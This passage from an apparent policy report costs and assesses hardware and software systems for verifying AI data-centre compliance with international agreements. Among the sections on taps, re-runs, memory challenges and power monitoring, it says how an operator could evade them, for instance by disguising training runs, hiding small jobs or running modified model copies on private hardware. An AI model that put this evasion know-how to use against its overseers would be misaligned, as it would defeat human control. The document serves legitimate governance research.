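The procedure also needs a deadline and a rule for cases that remain unclear. Counting every unexplained fault as an error gives the prover a reason to keep poor records, but counting every one as a violation may lead an honest prover to refuse to join. The parties could allow a fixed number of unexplained faults and treat any more as a violation, whatever the cause. The prover would have a strong incentive to keep its equipment reliable, and the verifier would not have to prove intent.

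## What it costs and how soon it could be ready

Verifying all computation at the example site would cost roughly $25 million over four years, or about 8 per cent of the price of the site's computing hardware. This figure is illustrative because nobody has built the whole system and detailed prices exist only for network taps.

Those prices come from Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), which also gives a price for the example site. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, cost about $9.3 billion. Dividing this by the 200,000 accelerators in Cankaya's calculation gives $46,500 each, or $465 million for the example site's 10,000. Cankaya assumes that a third of a data centre's cost goes on land, power supply, cooling and running the building, which leaves $310 million for hardware.

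### A budget for the example site

Recording traffic at the site's uplink is the cheapest part. For a site with 200,000 accelerators, Cankaya allows for 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture) and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals:

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

This is about 0.01 per cent of the site's cost, and it covers 100 times the traffic he expects from requests and answers. The example site would need a twentieth as much, or $44,000. Drawing a perimeter around each pod costs more because each one needs its own equipment. Suppose there are 40 pods, and each needs four FPGAs (three for the gateway's processors and a spare) and ten transceivers. The parts would then cost

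40 × (4 × $5,000 + 10 × $450) = $980,000.

In the table, the prices of tap parts and accelerators come from published estimates, and the wipe's duration comes from Amodo Design's estimate for one server tray. The other prices, quantities and staffing levels are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Parts for 40 pods and the uplink | $1.0 million |
| Current sensors | $100 for each accelerator | $1.0 million |
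| Filters and enclosures against hidden signals | $50,000 for each pod | $2.0 million |
| Storage of records | 12 petabytes at $50 per terabyte | $0.6 million |
| Auditing environment, including re-execution | 24 accelerators at $46,500, plus $1 million for the room and its links | $2.1 million |
| Guards and inspectors | 15 guards at $150,000 a year and 5 inspectors at $200,000 | $13.0 million |
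| Memory wipes | One 43-minute wipe a month, without the disks (0.1 per cent of capacity) | $0.5 million |
| Slower operation | 1 per cent of capacity | $4.7 million |
| **Total** | | **$24.9 million** |

Staff cost more than all the equipment. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, and the budget allows for three posts. The prover presumably employs guards already, but the verifier needs people it can trust to watch its own devices.

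The auditing environment has 24 accelerators because each of its three clusters must hold a copy of M, which needs eight. Speed hardly matters, since one accelerator could run a month's 3,700 checks in about three hours.

Storage could cost far more than the table shows. Twelve petabytes would hold a year of requests and answers if compression shrank them tenfold. If the site's total traffic were 100 times as large and the prover had to keep all of it, storage would cost $60 million, or 19 per cent of the hardware's price. The real cost should be lower, because much of the extra traffic would be files that the prover keeps anyway or can reproduce. Keeping records for a shorter time would also reduce the cost, but the verifier could not re-examine deleted records with better software. Until May 2026, US federal rules required civilian agencies at the highest of four logging levels to keep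 full recordings of their network traffic for 72 hours. At the example site, 72 hours of requests and answers would take about one petabyte, or $50,000 of storage, even without compression.

Slower operation could cost even more. The taps should add negligible delay, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token. But exact re-runs might require software that always adds numbers in the same order. An early version of such software cut throughput by 20 per cent, and losing that much capacity would cost $93 million. Logging the conditions that affect rounding avoids most of that loss.

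The table values lost capacity at what the prover paid for it. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 accelerators could earn $100,000 a day by selling answers. If all 40 pods earned that much every day, losing 1 per cent of capacity would cost the prover $58 million in revenue over four years. If a tap put one pod out of action for a day, the prover would lose about four times the price of the tap's parts.

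Rules about training may require taps on the fast links inside the site. Cankaya estimates that equipment to sample 0.01 per cent of the traffic between pods would cost about $25,000 per pod, or $1 million at the example site. Tapping links deeper in the network could raise the cost to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's price, or $7 million.

His cost figures for taps on the links to storage are inconsistent. The main text gives 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's price, but an appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent. The listed parts add up to the higher range only if about $40,000 per pod for new transceivers is included, although the appendix seems to treat that as an extra.

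### The 1 per cent target

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working draft, Cankaya says a retrofit should cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally less than 1 per cent. His note on taps sets a limit of 5 per cent for the taps alone. These are design targets based on what he expects companies and governments to accept. Nobody has measured the cost of a working system.

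At the example site, the budget meets the 10 per cent target ($31 million) but not the 1 per cent target ($3.1 million). The equipment alone costs $6.7 million, or 2.2 per cent. The draft doesn't say whether its target includes guards and lost capacity, which account for most of the total.

Others expect lower costs. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could slow AI development and verify that both were doing so. In their summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars worldwide, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That would be $0.5 million to $4.7 million at the example site. The estimate covers hardware in new data centres, whose designers can leave room for taps and choose suitable cables, so it isn't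 directly comparable with the full cost of retrofitting an old one.

### How costs change with size

Taps, sensors, filters, storage and lost capacity grow with the site, and in this budget they come to $9.8 million. The auditing environment and the staff, at $15.1 million, need not grow much. Scaling the budget in this way gives very different results for small and large sites:

| Accelerators | Costs that grow | Auditing environment and staff | Total as a share of hardware price |
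|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.0 million | $15.1 million | 52% |
| 10,000 | $9.8 million | $15.1 million | 8% |
| 200,000 | $196 million | $28.1 million, with twice the staff | 3.6% |

Small sites could share an auditing environment, but their records would then have to leave the building. An agreement could also require provers to move their accelerators into fewer, larger sites.

As a site grows, the computing needed for re-execution stays the same only if the verifier wants to detect a fixed share of false records. One modified copy of M on eight accelerators produces a much smaller share of the records at a larger site. At a site with 200,000 accelerators, the verifier would need about 75,000 checks instead of 3,700 to have the same chance of catching that copy. One accelerator could still run those checks in about 60 hours. Even zero-knowledge proofs, which take far more computing, could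 be practical for samples of a few hundred records.

### Security and political costs

A prover that agrees to verification must keep data it might otherwise delete. Cankaya notes that most privacy-focused AI services protect their customers by keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. To pass an audit, these services would have to store conversations for months. Thieves, courts and the prover's own government might want access to them. Encryption would help against thieves, but a government could order the prover to hand over the keys.

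Confidential computing hides customers' data even from the company that runs the machines. Customers who use it would also lose that protection, because the prover could give an auditor records of their traffic only if it crossed the taps unencrypted. Cankaya argues that taps offer a different protection, since they would record any attempt by the operator to send customers' data out. But they would not stop the operator from reading the data inside the building.

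A hostile verifier could try to steal the prover's weights and state secrets through the fibre that carries the hashes, through hidden signals, or by recruiting inspectors and guards. The prover can monitor the fibre and filter the signals. Cankaya suggests countering recruitment with inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another. This makes secret cooperation harder, but an inspector can still remember the layout of a building or how busy it was.

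Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling such a system "trustless" because the parties must still trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. Each must also trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot give either state a reason to keep the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Redundant devices partly answer the objection about hardware but not the others, so a budget should also include the cost of negotiating and maintaining the institutions.

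The prover would also depend on the verification equipment, because anyone who can stop the gateway can take the site's service offline. Spare devices protect against breakdowns but not against a deliberate shutdown. The parties could let the prover bypass a gateway that has stopped working, but the verifier would have no record of traffic during the bypass.

High fixed costs could concentrate power in the industry by forcing small operators to rent from large ones. Internationally, *Plan A* avoids a single global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. This arrangement limits what governments can do to one another but offers less protection to their citizens.

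The hardest risk to control may be that governments reuse the equipment for coercion. Cankaya wants the auditing environment to run new compliance software without new hardware, so that verification can adapt when the rules change. This would also let a government search customers' conversations for political dissent. If both parties must approve the software, neither can change it alone, but two governments might both approve such a search, and the customers would have no say. Publishing the approved software would at least let outsiders see what it searches for, though the prover might then find ways around it.

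### Readiness by component

"Deployed" in this table means in regular use somewhere, though not necessarily to verify AI. "Prototyped" means someone has tested a working version, and "proposed" means only a design or simulation exists.

| Component | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and storing traffic | Deployed in stock exchanges, defence networks and court-ordered interception | Data on real traffic at AI sites |
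| Taps that hash traffic | Prototyped | A secure commercial product |
| Gateway that neither party has to trust | Proposed, with a software simulation | Hardware and a secure alarm |
| Taps on fast internal links | Proposed | Proof that the links can spare the light |
| Current sensors | Prototyped on single GPUs | Tests on large systems and on modified copies |
| Memory wipes | Prototyped | Slow disks and uncooperative operators |
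| Timed memory challenges across a network | Proposed | Telling one server's memory from another's |
| Re-running inference | Prototyped | Tests on frontier models and fine-tuned copies |
| Re-running training | Prototyped on a small scale | Exact repeats of frontier runs |
| Auditing environment with several distrusted computers | Proposed | Secure installation and power supply |
| Automated inspectors | Prototyped | Resistance to manipulation |
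| Filters and enclosures | Deployed in small numbers to protect secrets | Versions that factories can make in bulk |
| Guards, inspections and whistleblower programmes | Deployed in other fields | Agreed access and legal protection |

Recording traffic is the most mature part. Roughly 100 US communications providers use one company's interception equipment. Every verdict depends on the auditing environment, which exists only as a design.

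The cost of filters and enclosures depends on how much hidden communication the parties will accept. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that tolerating a few kilobits a second makes defences much cheaper. The rule at the example site requires a much lower limit, so the $2 million in the budget may not be enough. The best existing power-line filters are also made in small numbers, mostly by hand.

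Limiting the links between chips is a simpler alternative for rules about training. In MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, experiments on AI accelerators showed that such limits affect training and inference differently. Amodo Design has separately prototyped a limit on each server tray. These results support the idea of fixed sets, which Kulp and colleagues introduced in 2024. Scher and Thiergart suggested speed limits for these sets. These limits don't help enforce a ban on running modified copies of M.

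*Fides*, a project that has built an open-source test version of a hashing tap, summarizes Amodo's review of the engineering work that *Plan A* needs. Of 17 workstreams, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so the summary contains a mistake or counts one workstream twice. Either way, most of the workstreams were not started or not on track.

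### Months to install, years to develop

Cankaya requires a design that can be deployed in weeks or months, so he rules out new AI chips and relies on parts that factories already make. Harack and colleagues estimate that serious work could develop ways to verify rules for data centres within about five years, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. The two timelines could both hold if development takes years and installation then takes months.

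The first steps could be quick. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Five engineers at $250,000 a year would cost $625,000 over six months. The gateway would still have to withstand attacks by a red team, and the parties would have to agree on its design, before factories could mass-produce it.

Some parts will take longer regardless of budget. Many of the fastest links between accelerators are copper cables, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap. Cankaya expects any solution for copper to need help from chip or switch makers and at least a year before manufacturing begins. Optical links are easier to tap, but even a small loss of light would measurably increase failures across a large site, judging by data from Meta's data centres.

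Parties that cannot wait could start with the connection between the site and the outside world. Cankaya recommends a small demonstration limited to inference, and makes taps on the links to storage the next priority. At the example site, such a system could begin recording M's requests and answers while engineers were still developing the auditing environment. The hashes would preserve evidence for later audits, but they would not deter a prover who expected the agreement to collapse before anyone could check them.

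### Funding and commitments

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The request does not commit any of the developers to paying for the tools or accepting inspections.

Two pilots are under way. Amodo is using a rack of NVIDIA H200s to test network taps combined with *DiFR*'s method of re-running inference. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded red team can attack it. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This independence matters because most tests of verification methods so far were run by the methods' own designers. But a rack is hundreds of times smaller than the example site,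 and neither pilot will show how often false alarms occur among 10,000 accelerators.

Public money for the larger effort is still mostly a request from advocates. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that governments speed up the development of verification technology. Amodo also wants companies and governments to say which claims they most need to verify, because some tools work for several rules and others for only one.

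## The two approaches compared case by case

Whether verifying all computation is worthwhile depends on which violation the verifier fears. The table compares the two approaches in six cases at the example site, assuming that the equipment works as intended. Identification here means the hashes, attestation, output tests and fingerprints that a verifier can apply to declared runs.

| Case | Identification | Comprehensive verification | Main source of error | Extra intrusion | Better approach |
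|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M runs with its filter | The weights match, so the declared runs used M | Re-runs match and the chip-hours add up, so the site probably complied | False alarms against an honest prover | The prover stores all traffic and opens a sample | Identification, if the claim covers only declared runs |
| M runs without its filter | The weights still match; attestation or a test request may show that the filter is off | The filter blocks a recorded exchange that the user received | Few exchanges would trigger the filter | The auditing environment reads many more exchanges | Close |
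| A fine-tuned or distilled copy runs under another name | The model is not M, though it may carry M's fingerprint | The verifier learns which weights gave the answers, and perhaps where they came from | Distilled copies may have no fingerprint | The prover commits to the weights and training records of every model | Comprehensive |
| M serves a forbidden use | Everything matches | The record contains the request and the answer, which someone must judge | The text may not reveal the purpose | Inspectors see customers' conversations and perhaps their identities | Comprehensive, but often inconclusive |
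| An undeclared job takes 1 per cent of capacity | Nothing, because the job is not on the list | Chip-hours, traffic or electrical current remain unexplained | The job resembles declared work or sends nothing out | Sensors, taps and memory tests cover every accelerator | Comprehensive |
| A copy runs on hidden or private hardware | Nothing | Nothing | The hardware is on no list | Searches and interviews extend beyond the site | Neither |

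### The close verdicts

Identification is enough for an honest prover until someone accuses it of running a modified copy of the model on supposedly idle machines. It may therefore also want all of its computation verified.

The missing filter is the hardest case to judge. A verifier can send the public endpoint a request that the approved filter always blocks. If M answers, the filter is off. This one test gives better evidence than 300 randomly chosen records, which would probably include nothing that the filter would have blocked. But the prover could leave the filter on for the public and switch it off for its own staff. Attestation would reveal this if the filter were part of the measured software and the verifier trusted the hardware. A domestic regulator might trust the hardware and so need only identification, but a rival state would need the staff's recorded exchanges.

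Identification can miss a renamed copy because the verifier may never think to test it. Suppose the prover fine-tunes M and declares the result as K, a customer-support model. Nobody has claimed that K is M, so the verifier has no claim to check. Under comprehensive verification, the prover must commit to K's weights. The auditing environment re-runs one of K's jobs to confirm that those weights produced the recorded answers, then compares the weights with M's. If the fine-tuning was light, the resemblance should be obvious. If the prover commits to M's own weights instead, an exact re-run will not reproduce the recorded answers.

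A distilled copy is harder to trace to M because its weights were not derived from M's. If the prover trained it at the site, the training record should contain M's answers, but otherwise the verifier can only compare the two models' behaviour. A rule allowing only registered models would avoid the problem, since any unregistered model would be a breach, but every harmless model at the site would need approval.

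### Knowing the computation but not the purpose

When M serves a forbidden use, identification does not detect the violation, because the model itself breaks no rule. Comprehensive verification at least keeps a record of the exchange. Cankaya and colleagues' design for recording traffic does not address which workloads the rules should allow or whether a declared workload complies.

Suppose a user asks M to rewrite a political message for 50 different audiences. The user could be an election campaign that signs its posts or a covert influence operation. M performs the same computation for both, so telling them apart would require evidence from outside the data centre, such as how the messages were posted.

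A user can also split a forbidden project into requests that look harmless on their own. If the project takes 50 exchanges out of the month's 100 billion, a random sample of 3,700 has about a two-in-a-million chance of including any of them. Grouping records by customer would make the project easier to recognise, but it would also give the inspector a detailed history of each customer's work. For this kind of rule, the parties may get more from checking customers' identities and investigating tips than from re-running more jobs.

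### One per cent of the site

An undeclared job using 1 per cent of capacity has 72,000 chip-hours a month. At the rate assumed earlier for the site's accelerators, it could perform

72,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ operations.

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, that is about the limit that a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would place on further training of a finished model. The job matters even though it is small for the site.

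Power meters are unlikely to find it, since even the lowest bound that Kimpson and colleagues reached for a single chip was 5.9 per cent of its capacity. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which identifies training by the rhythm of its steps, did better in simulations, detecting undisguised training in at least 96 per cent of five-minute observations with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of observations, but the method still detected 87 per cent of disguised runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train the model equally well.

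These results apply to a training run that takes up most of the site. In the simulation, the main job uses 90 per cent of peak power and eight smaller training jobs share the rest, about 1.25 per cent each. The method treats those eight as background that is present whether or not the operator is cheating. A hidden job using 1 per cent of the site would probably go undetected among them.

Better evidence would come from probes on individual accelerators, like the one Kimpson tested. An alarm would not prove that the prover had trained anything, because the monitor also flagged a run that discarded every change to the weights. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. If the hidden job only runs a finished copy of M, the verifier has to rely on network taps and memory tests.

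### How much fits outside a data centre

Both approaches fail when the copy runs on hardware the verifier does not know about, so it matters what such hardware can run. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI on personal devices, gives retail prices from April 2026. A $999 Mac Mini runs models of about 9 billion parameters, and machines costing $1,999 to $8,900 run models of up to 122 billion. *OpenJarvis* describes the largest models as running at full precision. But 122 billion weights at two bytes each take up 244 gigabytes, and the $1,999 machine has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold such a model only in compressed form.

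*Silicon Showdown* (2026) tests models of up to 80 billion parameters on high-end consumer hardware. On NVIDIA cards, even preparing a large model to run often took more memory than the card had, while Apple's software could run models compressed to 4 bits without that step.

Someone who can wait does not even need a graphics card. In *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model, also compressed to 4 bits, ran on the ordinary processors of two consumer computers. A desktop with a 2022 processor produced 2.36 tokens a second, and a machine with a 2018 mobile processor produced 0.62. Including the delay before the first token, a 500-token answer would take about four minutes on the newer machine and 15 on the older one. Both speeds are too slow for conversation, but even the older machine could produce more than 90 answers a day.

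M needs eight data-centre accelerators, so it would not fit on any of these machines without drastic compression, though a small distilled copy might. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper arguing that AI agents will move to personal devices, cites a 4-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on tests of finding information. The paper acknowledges a substantial gap in open-ended scientific reasoning, loosely specified programming and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from January 2025, so matching it does not mean matching the best models of 2026.

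How serious the gap is therefore depends on the rule. A small private copy could probably write propaganda or sort through stolen documents, but would be less useful for original weapons research. A ban on every modified copy of M, wherever it runs, cannot realistically be verified once the weights are outside secured sites. It is much easier to verify a ban on large-scale use, because such use requires hardware that is harder to hide.

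Even so, nobody can reliably find hardware clusters across a wide range of sizes. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the 2025 draft treaty would monitor any cluster equivalent to 16 or more H100s, but satellite images reliably reveal only clusters of about 10,000 or more. According to the paper, finding hidden hardware is the part of enforcement likely to fail first as dangerous work comes to need less computing.

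The draft treaty would cover some of this range with interviews, since building a data centre involves hardware vendors and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers. According to the draft, whistleblowers are also likely, because states would probably sign such a treaty only amid widespread concern about AI. Whistleblowers are plausible for a secret data centre but not for a computer under somebody's desk, which needs no staff. The parties can do more about such computers by protecting the weights before anyone copies them. Scher and Thiergart list this protection among the measures that must begin early.

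### A combined design

Because the cases call for different evidence, a verifier could run identification continuously, check a random sample of work each month, and use full verification only when a defined trigger occurs. At the example site, this might work as follows.

**On every declared run**, the prover commits to hashes of the weights, any adapter and the filter. Software compares them with the approved list, and the hardware signs the result if it can. The network taps hash the site's traffic, but nobody opens the records. These checks add little overhead, expose little information, and catch careless violations and honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong version of M.

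The auditing environment re-runs 300 randomly chosen records each month. If the prover logged a single copy's answers as M's, the chance of catching that copy is only 21 per cent in one month, but 94 per cent over a year if it keeps running.

Re-running records cannot check work that left no record, so the verifier also challenges the memory of accelerators that the prover says are idle. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a version that measures how long a GPU takes to compute hashes from data in its memory. The challenges come at random moments, and the GPU can keep working during them.

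Suppose a modified copy runs on eight of the 100 unexplained accelerators, and the verifier tests ten of the 100 at once. The chance of including at least one of the eight is

1 − (90 × 89 × … × 83) / (100 × 99 × … × 93) ≈ 58 per cent.

Four rounds a month raise this to 97 per cent, if the tests are reliable. A prover that ran the copy for only one hour a day, and restored the data afterwards, would be much harder to catch. Each round would then have a 2.4 per cent chance of catching it, and the verifier would need about 120 rounds a month, or four a day, to reach 95 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues raise a more basic problem, that such tests run on the prover's untrusted hardware. The verifier should therefore time the answers on its own equipment and compare them with the tap records.

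**After an agreed trigger**, such as repeated mismatches, the auditing environment opens more records from the affected machines and period, perhaps 3,700 instead of 300. Inspectors could also count the chips, supervise a memory wipe and check current sensors. If doubt remains, the parties could follow the draft treaty and switch off hardware that nobody can verify.

This design would handle the missing filter, the renamed copy and the undeclared job with far less intrusion than constant full verification. It would do little about rare forbidden uses and nothing about hidden hardware. A short violation could still succeed, so the design suits rules where one day's breach is tolerable. If a one-day breach could cause a catastrophe, the parties would need full verification from the start or would have to keep the weights off the machines.

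### Installing the equipment before a crisis

One objection to a design that waits for a trigger is that the equipment will arrive too late. The parts are not ready, and even if they were, installation would take weeks or months, while the prover could delete the copy on the first day. Harack and colleagues are less confident about agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies than about ordinary rules for data centres. Their rating for whether states could verify emergency agreements is "no" today and "maybe" after five years of serious effort.

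One reply is that the prover can install the equipment early and leave it dormant. The prover would then give up little privacy in normal times and only need to switch it on after a trigger. Whether this works depends on what "dormant" means. Suppose a modified copy runs from 1 to 20 March, and the trigger comes on 21 March.

| State of the equipment before the trigger | What the verifier can learn about 1–20 March | Burden in normal times |
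|---|---|---|
| Installed but switched off | Only what the prover left on its machines | Guards and maintenance |
| Recording hashes, with no records opened | Whatever crossed the taps | The same, plus storage |
| Recording hashes, with random checks | The same, with some chance of an alarm before 21 March | The same, plus a sample opened each month |

Installing equipment in advance but leaving it switched off therefore addresses only half of the objection. It avoids the installation delay, but only taps that are already recording preserve evidence from before the trigger.

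The reference recordings behind a monitor like Kimpson's may also go out of date during long inactivity, making the monitor less reliable. That monitor flagged 0.1 per cent of idle periods on one day and 9 per cent the next. Text generation looked stable, but only over five days. Nobody has shown that recordings made at installation would still be valid a year later, after software updates and new cooling settings. Nobody would notice that the recordings had gone out of date while the monitor was switched off.

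The verifier could hold frequent drills, switching on the full system at random times and running disguised training jobs to test whether the monitor detects them. This would also make activation routine, so switching the system on would no longer signal an accusation.

Idle equipment still needs protection, because it sits in the prover's own building and the prover has months alone with it. In the budget for the example site, the guards cost more than all the equipment, so leaving equipment idle would save less money than it seems to, and the main benefit would be privacy.

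The prover could also refuse to activate the system when the trigger comes. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can be treated as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. Refusal would be easier to notice if the taps were already recording, because the prover would have to disconnect a working system rather than find reasons to delay starting it.

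The parties can install equipment early only if it already exists. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor for monitoring chips in less than two years and then retrofit it, but they expect most verification methods to need years of research. If a crisis came sooner, the parties would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, intelligence work and inspectors. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' physical access can often replace missing technology.
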